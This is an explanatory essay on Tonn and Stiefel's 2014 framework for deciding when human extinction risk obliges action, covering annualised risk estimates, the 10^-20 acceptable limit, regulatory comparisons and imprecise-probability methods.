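# Tonn and Stiefel on when the risk of human extinction obliges society to act

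## The question Tonn and Stiefel asked in 2014

For most of history, people had little reason to think about human extinction outside religion. Scientists largely rejected the idea that any species could vanish until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that old bones from Siberia and North America belonged to extinct species, the mammoth and the mastodon. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual running down of the universe. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date a unified field of research on human extinction only to the early 2000s. By then a few writers had estimated the risk, and some of their estimates were high.

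In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (2014), Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel asked what a society must do when its best estimates of extinction risk exceed the limit it has set, and how much of its normal life it should give up to do it. They observed that many people agreed the risk was high and intolerable, but that there was little research on how to respond.

Tonn and Stiefel were both at the University of Tennessee in 2013. Tonn had trained in civil engineering and then urban planning, and taught in the political science department at Knoxville. He had long been working towards the question. In the 1980s, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he wrote about what he called 500-year problems, environmental problems that threaten societies over very long periods and involve large uncertainties. The philosopher John Rawls had asked what rules people would choose for their society if they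 did not know their own place in it. In *Philosophical Aspects of 500-Year Planning*, Tonn (1988) used this device to draw up a contract between generations. The contract guarantees every potential person the possibility of existing and limits the risks that people may have to endure because their ancestors abused the environment.

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, set that limit at 10^-20 or less. Checking the actual risk against the limit requires an estimate of the probability of extinction. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, reviewed seven ways of making one, from asking people for their guesses to heavy computer modelling of possible worlds. They concluded that none of the existing estimates came from a rigorous method, and they recommended combining several methods. So by 2014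 Tonn had a limit and some candidate methods for checking whether the risk exceeded it, but no account of what should follow if it did.

The gap was real, though somewhat narrower than the 2014 abstract makes it sound, because people had already proposed things to do. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended more research, an international framework for sharing the costs, and deliberate efforts to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. He even defended a preemptive strike, as a last resort, on a country about to release a lethal technology. He wrote that the strike should reduce the threat to "an acceptable level" and go no further, but he put no figure on that level. The literature lacked a schedule showing how much effort a risk calls for, given its size and how well it is known.

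Tonn and Stiefel used three frameworks. The first is a set of patterns describing how extinction risk might change over the next 1,000 years, with lower and upper probabilities marking the range the evidence supports. The second is a set of three philosophical perspectives on what people now owe to future generations, which they call no regrets, fairness and maintaining options. The third is a scale of six levels of action, from doing nothing (Level I) to an extreme war footing in which societies organize their economies around reducing the risk (Level VI). Each pairing of a risk pattern with a perspective points to a level of action, and Tonn and Stiefel close the article by assessing the combinations. In the abstract they name only the two ends of the scale, leaving the individual patterns and the recommendation for each combination to the body of the article.

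### Putting the estimates on one scale

Published estimates of extinction risk cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. In their introduction, Tonn and Stiefel cite a 19% risk before 2100, from a survey at a 2008 conference, and a 30% risk over five centuries, from the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie's percentage is higher, but it implies a lower average risk per year.

The usual unit is the annual probability. Assume that the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. If P is the probability of extinction over the whole period, the chance of survival is also 1 − P. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

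p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

For the conference figure P is 0.19 and n is 92, the number of years from 2008 to 2100, and p comes to about 0.23% a year. For Leslie's figure P is 0.30 and n is 500, and p comes to about 0.07% a year. The conference participants were therefore more than three times as pessimistic as Leslie, year for year. (Dividing 19% by 92 gives 0.21%, which is a little low. The risk in a late year only counts if humanity has survived the earlier ones, so each year has to carry slightly more than an equal share.)

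The formula assumes a constant rate. A risk of 2.1% a year for a decade, followed by 82 years of no risk, also produces a total of about 19%, but a government facing that decade would want to act very differently from one facing 0.23% a year indefinitely. The assumption is even less safe over longer periods. Over 1,000 years, the horizon that Tonn and Stiefel chose, 0.23% a year gives a 90% chance of extinction, and 0.07% a year gives about 51%, though nobody at the conference had offered a view on the year 3000. An annual figure helps compare estimates but is a poor forecast, which is one reason to describe how the risk changes over time instead of giving a single rate.

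### How good the figures were

Converting the estimate also doesn't make it more reliable. The 19% comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which reported the results of an informal questionnaire handed out at a conference in Oxford that July. Participants gave their best guesses for a list of disasters. The median guess for extinction was 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and they warned that the results deserved "a grain of salt". People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are also not a random sample of informed people.

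Leslie's 30% is a personal judgment and a lower bound. The engineer Ronald Bracewell reviewed Leslie's book *The End of the World* in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). He quoted Leslie, who "feels inclined to say" that the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries is "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained that Leslie had catalogued the separate dangers at length but declined to combine them, even though any actuary could calculate a joint probability year by year.

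A few weeks before the book came out, Leslie (1996) had given a different number, 40%, in *The end is nigh*. He had started from about 5%, a "guesstimate" based on the particular dangers, and had raised it because of the doomsday argument. This argument starts from the fact that roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born is alive today. People living now have a fairly ordinary place among all human births if humanity dies out soon, but an extraordinarily early one if it lasts for millions of years or fills the galaxy. Since one should hesitate to believe oneself so exceptional, the argument goes, early extinction deserves more credence than the dangers alone would suggest. Leslie's revision raises the annual risk tenfold, from about 0.01% to 0.10%, and the whole increase depends on probabilistic reasoning that remains disputed. Bostrom thought that humanity's actual case does not meet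 some of the conditions for applying the argument. A reader who rejects the argument should probably discount most of Leslie's figure.

These are weaknesses in the sources. In three other places the trouble lies in how the introduction uses them.

The astronomer Martin Rees appears there for his even odds on the present century, but those odds were for the survival of civilization, not of the species. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of Rees's book *Our Final Century*, quoted him as putting the odds at no better than even that "our present civilisation on earth" will last to 2100. The mistake is easy to make because the book's subtitle promised a "50-50 threat to humanity's survival", and Tickell suspected the publishers of wanting to frighten readers. Fifteen years later, in an interview for Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, Rees called it "most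 unlikely" that the species would be wiped out, though he expected serious setbacks to civilization. A collapse of civilization would be a catastrophe, but in at least some scenarios survivors could rebuild, so its probability cannot stand in for the probability of extinction.

The figure of almost 10% within a century comes from the *Stern Review*, the 2006 report on the economics of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern's team needed a rate at which to discount the welfare of future generations, and they held that the only sound ethical reason for discounting it is that those generations might never exist. They therefore treated the discount rate as the annual chance that some outside shock, such as a meteorite, destroys humanity. A rate of 0.1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of extinction over a hundred years. The team assumed this rate for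 their model and gathered no evidence that the true chance is 9.5%. They remarked that the figure "seems high", because a species facing such odds throughout its past would hardly have lasted this long. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* is about 1 in 10^130. This rules out 0.1% as the historical rate but not as the present one, since nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are new. Stern's team tabulated the extinction odds for different discount rates mainly to show how implausible higher rates were. A rate of 1.5% would imply a 78% chance of extinction within the century.

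The introduction also cites Tonn's own survey of the public but, oddly, overstates its result. It says that 45% of respondents expected humans to go extinct within 1,000 years. In Tonn (2009), *Beliefs about human extinction*, 45% of the almost 600 people who answered a web questionnaire believed that humans will become extinct at some time. Many of those thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, but others put it 5,000 or more years away, so the share who expected it within a millennium must be below 45%. The annual formula can't use either figure, because the proportion of people who believe in an eventual extinction is not the probability of one. The survey is more informative about who holds the belief. Secular respondents were more likely to hold it than Protestants, as were older people and those who felt that humans have little control over their future.

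All three slips make extinction look nearer or better established than the sources do. No plausible correction would bring the risk within the limit of 10^-20, which is far below every one of these estimates, including Leslie's original 5%. The slips matter more for the choice among six levels of action, because a society deciding between modest spending and a war footing would want to know whether its 10% came from research or was an assumed parameter.

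### The article and its field

The best-known guide to action at the time was a rule that Bostrom had proposed in 2002 and called maxipok: maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, restated and defended it. Existential risk, as he defines it, is wider than extinction risk. It also covers permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. (His own early estimate, that a probability below 25% would be misguided, concerns this wider category and has no time limit, so there is no n with which to turn it into an annual risk.)

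The case for maxipok rests on a calculation of expected lives saved. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, the future holds at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point then saves 10^8 lives in expectation. Bostrom offered the rule as an aid to setting priorities and accepted that there are other moral ends. But the calculation doesn't show when a society has done enough, because a further reduction has enormous expected value however small the remaining risk. And someone who doubts that merely possible lives count in this way may see no reason to start reducing the risk.

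Tonn approached the problem from planning. Scholars in futures studies, the academic study of the future, regard H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) as the field's founding text. Beard and Torres say Wells aimed to map possible, probable and preferable futures scientifically. *Futures*, which published the 2014 article, is a journal in that tradition, and Tonn was a consulting editor. He and Donald MacGregor had also introduced its 2009 special issue on extinction. Their introduction, *Are we doomed?* (Tonn and MacGregor 2009), presented papers on nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, with the general message that killing off the last humans would be difficult but that several disasters might combine to do it.

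At a planning conference in Halifax, Canada, covered in Spacing's *Planning for the (very) long run*, Tonn urged young planners to think hundreds, thousands and even tens of thousands of years ahead. Halifax's own strategy spanned 25 years. Tonn regarded planning as the only established public function with a long-term focus. The 2014 framework looks like a planner's work because it has a fixed horizon, a range of projections and a graded set of responses that a government could in principle adopt.

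It also rests on obligation, whereas maxipok rests on expected value, so the two can call for different actions. A society that has brought its risk just under an acceptable limit has met its obligation, but under maxipok it should keep reducing the risk if a cheap way to do so is available. A society above the limit is obliged to act whether or not anyone accepts Bostrom's calculations about future lives. The obligation therefore depends on where the limit is set and what could justify setting it there.

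## Setting an acceptable risk of extinction

The limit of 10^-20 is a chance of one in a hundred billion billion. Tonn derived it from three obligations to future generations, which he called fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. He worked out the largest risk of extinction that each obligation allows, and all three figures were at or below 10^-20. In the abstract, he does not explain how he calculated each figure or state what period it covers.

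In a companion paper, *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, he suggested a planning horizon of 1,000 years, but that doesn't settle whether 10^-20 is an annual limit or a total for the whole period. If it is the total, the annual limit is 10^-23, and if it is the annual limit, the total is 10^-17. The limit is extraordinarily strict even on the annual reading, which is the more lenient of the two.

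### The obligations

Fairness is the easiest of the three to connect with ordinary regulation. It most naturally means, in the spirit of Tonn's 1988 contract between generations, that nobody should face a greater danger merely for being born later. Turning this into a number requires a risk that people today refuse to accept for themselves and a way to scale it from a few deaths to human extinction. Tonn may have done roughly this, since the framework behind *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* covers both premature, involuntary deaths from environmental risks and human extinction.

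The idea of unfinished business is that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut short projects humanity hasn't completed. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, partly because it involves "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, counts Tonn's article among the earlier works that hint at this idea, and develops it. The main example is science, which each generation takes further than any individual could. Building a just society doesn't count in the same way, because it is only a reason to live well together if humanity continues. Knutzen also accepts the odd consequence that this particular argument against extinction would no longer apply if humanity ever completed all its worthwhile projects.

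If an obligation has an end point, we can use it to calculate an acceptable risk. Suppose the unfinished business will take a billion years and a society wants a 99% chance of finishing it. The annual risk then has to stay below about 10^-11, which is a billion times higher than Tonn's limit of 10^-20. At Tonn's limit, humanity would have a 99% chance of lasting a billion billion years, long after the last stars have burned out. Deriving that limit would have required something more, such as near-certainty of finishing or a weight for the number of people who would lose out.

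Maintaining options means leaving later generations free to choose how they live. Extinction removes every option, but a society could also fail this obligation without dying out, for example by locking its descendants into a single way of life. The obligation therefore overlaps with Bostrom's wider category of existential risk. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, still list maintaining options as an obligation, alongside bequeathing sustainable societies and protecting what is essential to being human. They treat preventing extinction as a separate obligation and attach no numerical limit to it.

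By 2014, Tonn and Stiefel had dropped "unfinished business" from their list of obligations and added "no regrets", while keeping "fairness" and "maintaining options". Neither article's abstract explains the change, and the new phrase could mean at least two things. In climate policy, a no-regrets measure is one worth taking even if the danger turns out to be unreal, such as insulating houses, which saves money whatever the climate does. In that sense, the obligation would be undemanding. But the phrase could also mean that people facing the end should have no cause to regret what humanity had left undone, in which case the change is mostly in name. The 10^-20 limit is based on the three obligations from 2009, so it would be a mistake to assume that "no regrets" has a number of its own.

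### From one accident to the whole species

Regulators have long set limits on the risk of much smaller disasters. Aircraft designers must show that any failure capable of destroying the plane will occur no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. An airliner that flew around the clock would then have at most about a 1 in 114,000 chance of that failure each year. For nuclear waste sites, the UK's National Radiological Protection Board set a ceiling of 10^-5 a year on the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed, and wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it fell below 10^-6.

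A risk of one in a million may be low enough for individual deaths but too high for extinction, because a limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish hazards that kill people separately from those that kill everyone at once. In a world of eight billion people, a hazard might give each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any given year. If it strikes people separately, about 8,000 die every year and the species survives. If it strikes either everyone or no one, each person's risk is the same, but humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of extinction every year, or about one in a thousand over 1,000 years.

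The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, worked out what consistency with the nuclear limits would require. He was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction and eventually consume the Earth. One group of physicists had argued from the observed rate of supernovae that the chance of this over the collider's ten years was below 2 × 10^-8, and had called that bound safe. Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got an expected loss of up to 120 lives. No government, he thought, would have authorized a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. (He agreed that the true risk was probably zero. His complaint was that the bound alone didn't show it.)

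Kent derived his own limit in two steps. The waste rules require operators to keep the probability of an accident that would typically kill about five people below 10^-6 a year. Kent assumed that killing many people is at least as bad, per person, as killing one. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five, so the limit on killing everyone should be at least a billion times lower, or 10^-15 a year. He then included future generations. His calculation resembles Bostrom's, but it assumes ten billion people alive at a time instead of one billion and gives a total of 10^17 lives. That is ten million times the number alive at any one time, so the limit falls to 10^-22 a year. Kent thought the acceptable risk should be far below both figures.

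Tonn's 10^-20 lies between the two. Six years before Tonn's article, Kent had mentioned 10^-20 as an example of a cut-off on which people were unlikely to agree. But Kent was asking how much risk a single, avoidable activity may add, whereas Tonn's limit applies to the risk of human extinction from all causes.

### Whether anyone could show that the limit is met

Humanity's long survival is strong evidence against a high natural risk of extinction, as Stern's team had noticed, but much weaker evidence against a low one. For a small annual risk p, the chance of surviving T years is roughly e^(−pT). This is close to 1 whenever p is much smaller than 1/T, so surviving that long is almost no evidence against risks that low.

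Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this reasoning to all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has thought of. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, the species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so they considered it almost certain that the natural risk is lower. With an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, it would have had about a one-in-ten chance, so the natural risk is probably below that figure too. Counting the two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the probable bound to 1 in 870,000.

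The record may be biased, because a species that died young would have left nobody to study it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. In the simplest, where this happens by chance, correcting for the bias less than doubles the bounds. The bias becomes severe only if science needs a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they found implausible.

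None of this comes near 10^-20. Humanity would have had a 99.8% chance of surviving 200,000 years at an annual risk of 10^-8, and a practically certain one at 10^-20, so we can't use the record to distinguish the two risks. Ruling out anything above 10^-20, even by the loose one-in-ten test, would take a record of about 2 × 10^20 years, or 17 billion times the age of the universe. The record for human-made dangers is far shorter. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and by the same test, 81 years of survival rule out only annual risks above about 2.8%.

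Theory can sometimes give stronger evidence that a risk is low than a past record can. Physicists at Los Alamos concluded from well-established principles that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They didn't estimate a probability, though the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that the calculated chance had been slightly below three in a million, the highest he would have accepted. Hans Bethe, a leading figure in that work, suspected that Compton had made the number up. Any argument of this kind might also contain a mistake, and the chance that a group of experts has overlooked something is surely higher than 10^-20, however good they are.

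At least one hazard has a usable risk estimate, and it is far above Tonn's limit. Kent cites a chance of about 10^-8 a year that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth. Allowing for possible survivors, he put the extinction risk at 10^-8 to 10^-9. That is at least a hundred billion times Tonn's limit, and it would remain even if people gave up every dangerous technology. Telescopes and deflection missions could lower the risk, but hardly by enough to meet the limit. It is therefore puzzling that the abstract of *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* describes the standard for human extinction as already met, "by chance, not by design". Perhaps Tonn thought that humanity would survive any such impact, or had a looser standard in mind there.

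### Whether the limit should be so strict

If 10^17 lives would be lost to extinction, Tonn's limit of 10^-20 a year allows an expected loss of one life every thousand years. The nuclear regulators' limit for waste sites is stricter, allowing about one every 200,000 years. Anyone who accepts the nuclear limit and counts future people equally ought to find Tonn's limit rather lax.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how we value those future people. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly, so the number of deaths can't be all that makes extinction special. Some philosophers think the number of flourishing lives that would never begin is what matters. Others want to conserve humanity as a valuable thing that already exists, and a few, such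 as David Benatar, think it would be better if there were no more people. Kent himself wondered who would lose if future generations never existed. He answered that both they and we would, and admitted that either answer raises difficulties. Without future lives, his argument supports a limit of only 10^-15, a hundred thousand times higher than Tonn's.

Because extinction is irreversible, even people who reject counting future lives have reason to support a strict limit on its risk. Aviation regulators can tighten a limit that proves too loose after crashes occur, but nobody would survive an extinction to correct the limit that allowed it.

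Consent also matters, because people can choose not to fly but can't opt out of a global catastrophe, and nobody can ask future generations what risk they would accept. Kent draws a comparison with an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the danger. It could hardly excuse itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes. This seems right, but it applies to risks that some people impose on others, and nobody imposes the risk of an asteroid impact. Consent is therefore a better argument for a strict limit on man-made risk than for one on total risk.

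The comparison with nuclear waste also makes the strict limit look more reasonable than it is, because the waste rules apply to one site at a time. Societies tolerate much more risk from all their hazards combined. Road traffic alone kills more than a million people a year. An extinction limit that allowed the same expected loss, again with 10^17 lives at stake, would be about 10^-11 a year, a billion times laxer than Tonn's. People accept the danger of roads because roads are useful, but a fixed limit on extinction risk ignores a risk's benefits and the cost of removing it. Kent partly conceded this point, noting that collider research might one day lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives. That could justify a risk, though it couldn't make the risk negligible.

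More seriously, the limit may be unattainable. Kent had heard his own criteria called impossibly Utopian. He replied that with enough care people could reduce the risk from any specific mechanism by many orders of magnitude, but that the policy would need reconsidering if it became clear that nobody could apply it consistently. The asteroid estimate seems enough to show that nobody could consistently apply a limit on the total risk. A society can't be at fault for missing a target that no society could reach, so 10^-20 makes more sense as an ideal than as the boundary of an obligation.

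Some policymakers at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser rule, the "asteroid test", under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, or about 10^-9 a year. Kent objected that one danger is no reason to add another. Even if a society adopted 10^-9, Leslie's estimate of 0.07% a year and the Oxford conference's of 0.23% would exceed it by a factor of several hundred thousand or more. On those estimates, society has to act whether the limit is 10^-9 or 10^-20. The choice of limit affects only when society may stop, and under the stricter one no achievable reduction would be enough.

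## Describing extinction risk when the probability is uncertain

An annual risk of 0.07% could be a rate measured over thousands of cases or one philosopher's hunch, and the figure alone doesn't show which. Tonn and Stiefel used lower and upper probabilities, which make the difference visible. Tonn had earlier written about such ranges in *Imprecise probabilities and scenarios* (2005).

### What the two ends of a range mean

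In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer worked out a way to measure how far a body of evidence supports a claim. In ordinary probability theory, a 10% chance of rain implies a 90% chance of no rain. Support doesn't work like that. The evidence might support rain to degree 0.1 and no rain to degree 0.5, leaving 0.4 uncommitted. The lower probability of a claim, in the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, is the support for it. The upper probability is whatever remains after subtracting the support for its opposite:

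upper probability of X = 1 − lower probability of not-X.

The uncommitted share might all turn out to favour X, so only support for the opposite counts against it.

Suppose that, based on the evidence, an analyst assigns 0.000001 of the total belief to extinction this year, 0.999 to survival and 0.000999 to neither. The lower probability of extinction is then 10^-6, and the upper probability is 1 − 0.999, or 10^-3. Because the event is so improbable, assigning less than a thousandth of the total to neither outcome is enough to make the upper probability 1,000 times the lower. If this range stayed the same for 1,000 years, the total risk would be between about 0.1% (1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1000) and about 63% (1 − (1 − 10^-3)^1000).

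The statistician Peter Walley reached the same rule by considering bets. Earlier in the century, Bruno de Finetti had treated a person's probability for an event as the fair price of a bet on it, assuming that anyone who wouldn't buy the bet at some price should be happy to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built a full theory without it in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lower probability in Walley's theory is the most a person would pay for a bet that returns one unit, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. If a bet pays a million dollars should humanity die out this year, someone with the range above would buy it for up to $1, sell it for $1,000 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

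Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) report in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that the forecasting site Metaculus opened a market on human extinction but could only ask users to trade "in good faith". For extinction, the two ends of the probability range are easier to think of in terms of evidence.

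Ranges can also distinguish states of knowledge that a single number would represent identically. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should put the chance of heads at 0.5. Someone with a coin of unknown bias might also say 0.5, because they have no reason to favour either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents belief about the tested coin by 0.5 and belief about the untested one by the whole range from 0 to 1. The width of a range is only a rough guide to how little anyone knows, because plentiful evidence can also produce a wide range if it conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased. A society with a wide range for extinction would need to know whether it lacks research or has research that conflicts.

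### Two curves over 1,000 years

Each of Tonn and Stiefel's patterns can be graphed as two curves, one for the lower end of each year's probability range and one for the upper end. The patterns differ in how likely extinction is, in the area between the curves, and in how both change over time.

The area under the curve is H, the sum of the annual risks over the whole period. If the annual risks are small, the total risk is close to 1 − e^(−H). In the worked example, the area under the upper curve is 1, which gives the total risk of 63%, and the area under the lower curve is 0.001, which gives the 0.1%. The area between the curves is the part of H that remains uncertain.

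The narrowing, widening and rising ranges in this table are illustrations, not Tonn and Stiefel's own patterns.

| Illustration | Annual range at the start | Annual range after 1,000 years | Total risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10^-6 to 10^-3 | 10^-6 to 10^-3 | 0.1% to 63% |
| Narrowing | 10^-6 to 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 0.1% to 39% |
| Widening | 10^-6 | 10^-6 to 10^-3 | 0.1% to 39% |
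| Rising | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 2% to 19% |

In the narrowing case, the upper curve falls in a straight line, perhaps because people learn that a feared technology is harmless. In the widening case, it rises in a straight line, because people understand the present better than the distant future. The area between the curves is the same in both cases, and so are the totals. On the upper curve, however, the risk of extinction in the first century is 9% if the range narrows and 0.5% if it widens.

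A range can also narrow because its lower end rises. If the lower curve climbed to 10^-3 while the upper curve stayed at 10^-3, the area between them would again be the same, but the total risk would be between 39% and 63%. The area therefore means little unless we also know how high the curves are.

The rising case, in which dangerous technology might be spreading, is harder to classify. Both curves grow a hundredfold, and the upper figure is always ten times the lower. The gap between them therefore stays constant on a logarithmic scale, which is convenient for numbers this small, but grows a hundredfold on an ordinary scale. The gap on the ordinary scale is what affects the total risk.

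### Where the numbers would come from

The seven methods that Tonn and Stiefel compared in 2013 are the obvious candidates for drawing the curves. The simplest method asks people for an overall probability. In a "whole evidence Bayesian" assessment, the assessor divides the risk into separate threats and judges each one, so that others can revise one part without redoing the rest. Bayesian networks map the conditions that could lead to extinction and attach probabilities to the links between them. Evidential reasoning, the last of the traditional methods, records how far each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction.

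Tonn and Stiefel also considered three newer methods. In the first, an assessor builds a simple causal model of extinction and scans existing knowledge for anything that affects its parts. In the second, the assessor imagines extinction scenarios until no more come to mind, then judges what share of all possible futures they make up. The third and most demanding method is to model possible worlds on a computer.

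Evidential reasoning naturally produces lower and upper probabilities, because it lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Beard and colleagues give the example of someone who judges that human adaptability supports survival over the next 1,000 years to degree 0.3 and extinction to degree 0.1. On that evidence alone, the probability of extinction ranges from 10% to 70%.

Suppose an independent piece of evidence supports survival to degree 0.5 and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Dempster's rule combines the two pieces of evidence by multiplying each share of one by each share of the other. A product counts towards an outcome if both shares support it, or if one does and the other is uncommitted. If one share supports extinction and the other survival, the rule discards the product, which here is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for extinction, 0.60 for survival and 0.30 uncommitted. Dividing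 each by 0.95, so that they add up to 1 again, gives a range for extinction of about 5% to 37%, roughly half as wide as before. The rule requires independent evidence, and because it discards contradictions, it can make badly conflicting evidence look more settled than it is.

Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods partly by how much work they require from assessors and organizers. They also considered how well each method can model extinction and incorporate scientific estimates of contributing events, how transparent it is, and whether academics would accept it, policymakers could use it and non-experts could follow it. They considered accuracy too, but only in other contexts, because nobody could check a forecast of extinction after the event. They advised combining the methods, in part by giving all the results to a panel of experts who would make overall judgments.

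Beard and colleagues endorsed most of these recommendations but objected to the panel. They thought it would lose insight and introduce bias by blending quite different perspectives into one, and that the extra work might discourage researchers from attempting a study. They preferred to let researchers choose the method that suits their purpose. This seems right for research, but a government choosing a level of action still needs a single description of the risk. A range wide enough to cover the experts' separate results could provide one without forcing them to agree.

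In practice, few researchers had followed either piece of advice. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Nobody had yet used evidential reasoning well in this field. Few of the people offering probabilities reported any training in judging their own uncertainty, although a few hours is enough for most people. One author who estimated the risk of nuclear war openly selected evidence so as not to appear "alarmist". Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and Ron Fouchier's estimate from the same model differed from theirs by more than seven orders of magnitude.

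Beard and colleagues rated Bayesian networks, adaptations of large scientific models and structured questioning of experts most highly, though all three are difficult for a small team. David Manheim's interviews with infectious-disease experts show the value of careful questioning. The experts tended to deny that a natural disease could kill a billion people. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still called it impossible. An expert's first answer of "practically zero" may therefore reflect how unfamiliar the question is.

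The evidence remains much better for natural hazards than for man-made ones. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the chance that one strikes in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. No comparable evidence exists for engineered viruses or AI. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, with AI accounting for most of it at one in ten, but he intended his figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates. Katja Grace and colleagues later surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. The survey is better evidence of what researchers believe than of the risk itself.

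### When a range is too wide, too exact or too long

An honest probability range may be too wide to base a decision on. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. Over a century, the probability would be anywhere from about 0.1% to almost 100%. They observe that policymakers may dismiss such a wide range as a sign that nobody knows anything, or turn it into a single number.

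The estimated risk depends heavily on how a range of probabilities is reduced to a single number. For a range from 10^-6 to 10^-3 a year, the ordinary average of the two ends is about 5 × 10^-4, which gives a 39% chance of extinction over 1,000 years. The geometric average, which is the midpoint in orders of magnitude, is about 3 × 10^-5 and gives 3%. Rowe and Beard think a high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention, but this doesn't settle how far the upper end should determine what society does.

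The width of a range doesn't always matter. All of that range is above Tonn's limit of 10^-20, so the risk exceeds the limit wherever in the range it falls. If the limit were 10^-4, the same range would leave it unclear whether the risk exceeded the limit.

Under the standard way of updating, some probability ranges never narrow, no matter how much research is done. Suppose a person considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible for the claim that humanity will die out within 1,000 years, and then finds evidence ten times as likely if the claim is false. Updating each probability separately still leaves a range of 0 to 1, so the person has learned nothing. If the person had started with a range of 1% to 99%, the same evidence would have changed it to about 0.1% to 91%. Walley accepted that complete ignorance has this effect and recommended starting from something slightly short of it. Dempster's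 rule avoids the problem because combining complete ignorance with new evidence returns the new evidence unchanged.

A range can also be falsely precise. The philosopher Mark Kaplan complained that a person forced to name a probability might say 0.8 without any reason to choose that number. The same complaint applies to the ends of a range. If nobody can justify a single figure for the probability of extinction this year, it is hard to see why the lower end should be 10^-6 and not 2 × 10^-6. One could put a range around each end, and then ranges around those, with no natural stopping point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer is to make the model only as complicated as the decision requires. That seems fair if a society rounds the ends to the nearest power of ten and checks whether moving them would change its choice.

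Any theoretical argument that a risk is tiny may contain an overlooked mistake, and that possibility limits how low the upper probability can credibly go. An upper probability of 10^-12 from a single analysis is therefore not a reliable upper bound. Sandberg met this problem when he and his colleagues assessed the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. In *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*, he recommended several independent analyses, although he admitted that producing them is a hassle.

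The length of the curves is hardest to defend. Someone drawing them in 1014 for the millennium ahead would have had no reason to include nuclear weapons, and a curve drawn now for the year 3000 presumably has omissions just as large. Beard and colleagues report that even "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting world events, did much worse on questions more than 12 months ahead. Nobody has data on the annual risk from technologies that don't exist yet. Someone drawing the curves can acknowledge this by making the range very wide for later centuries, but then the shape of the curves reflects their author's assumptions and gives a government little information about the future.

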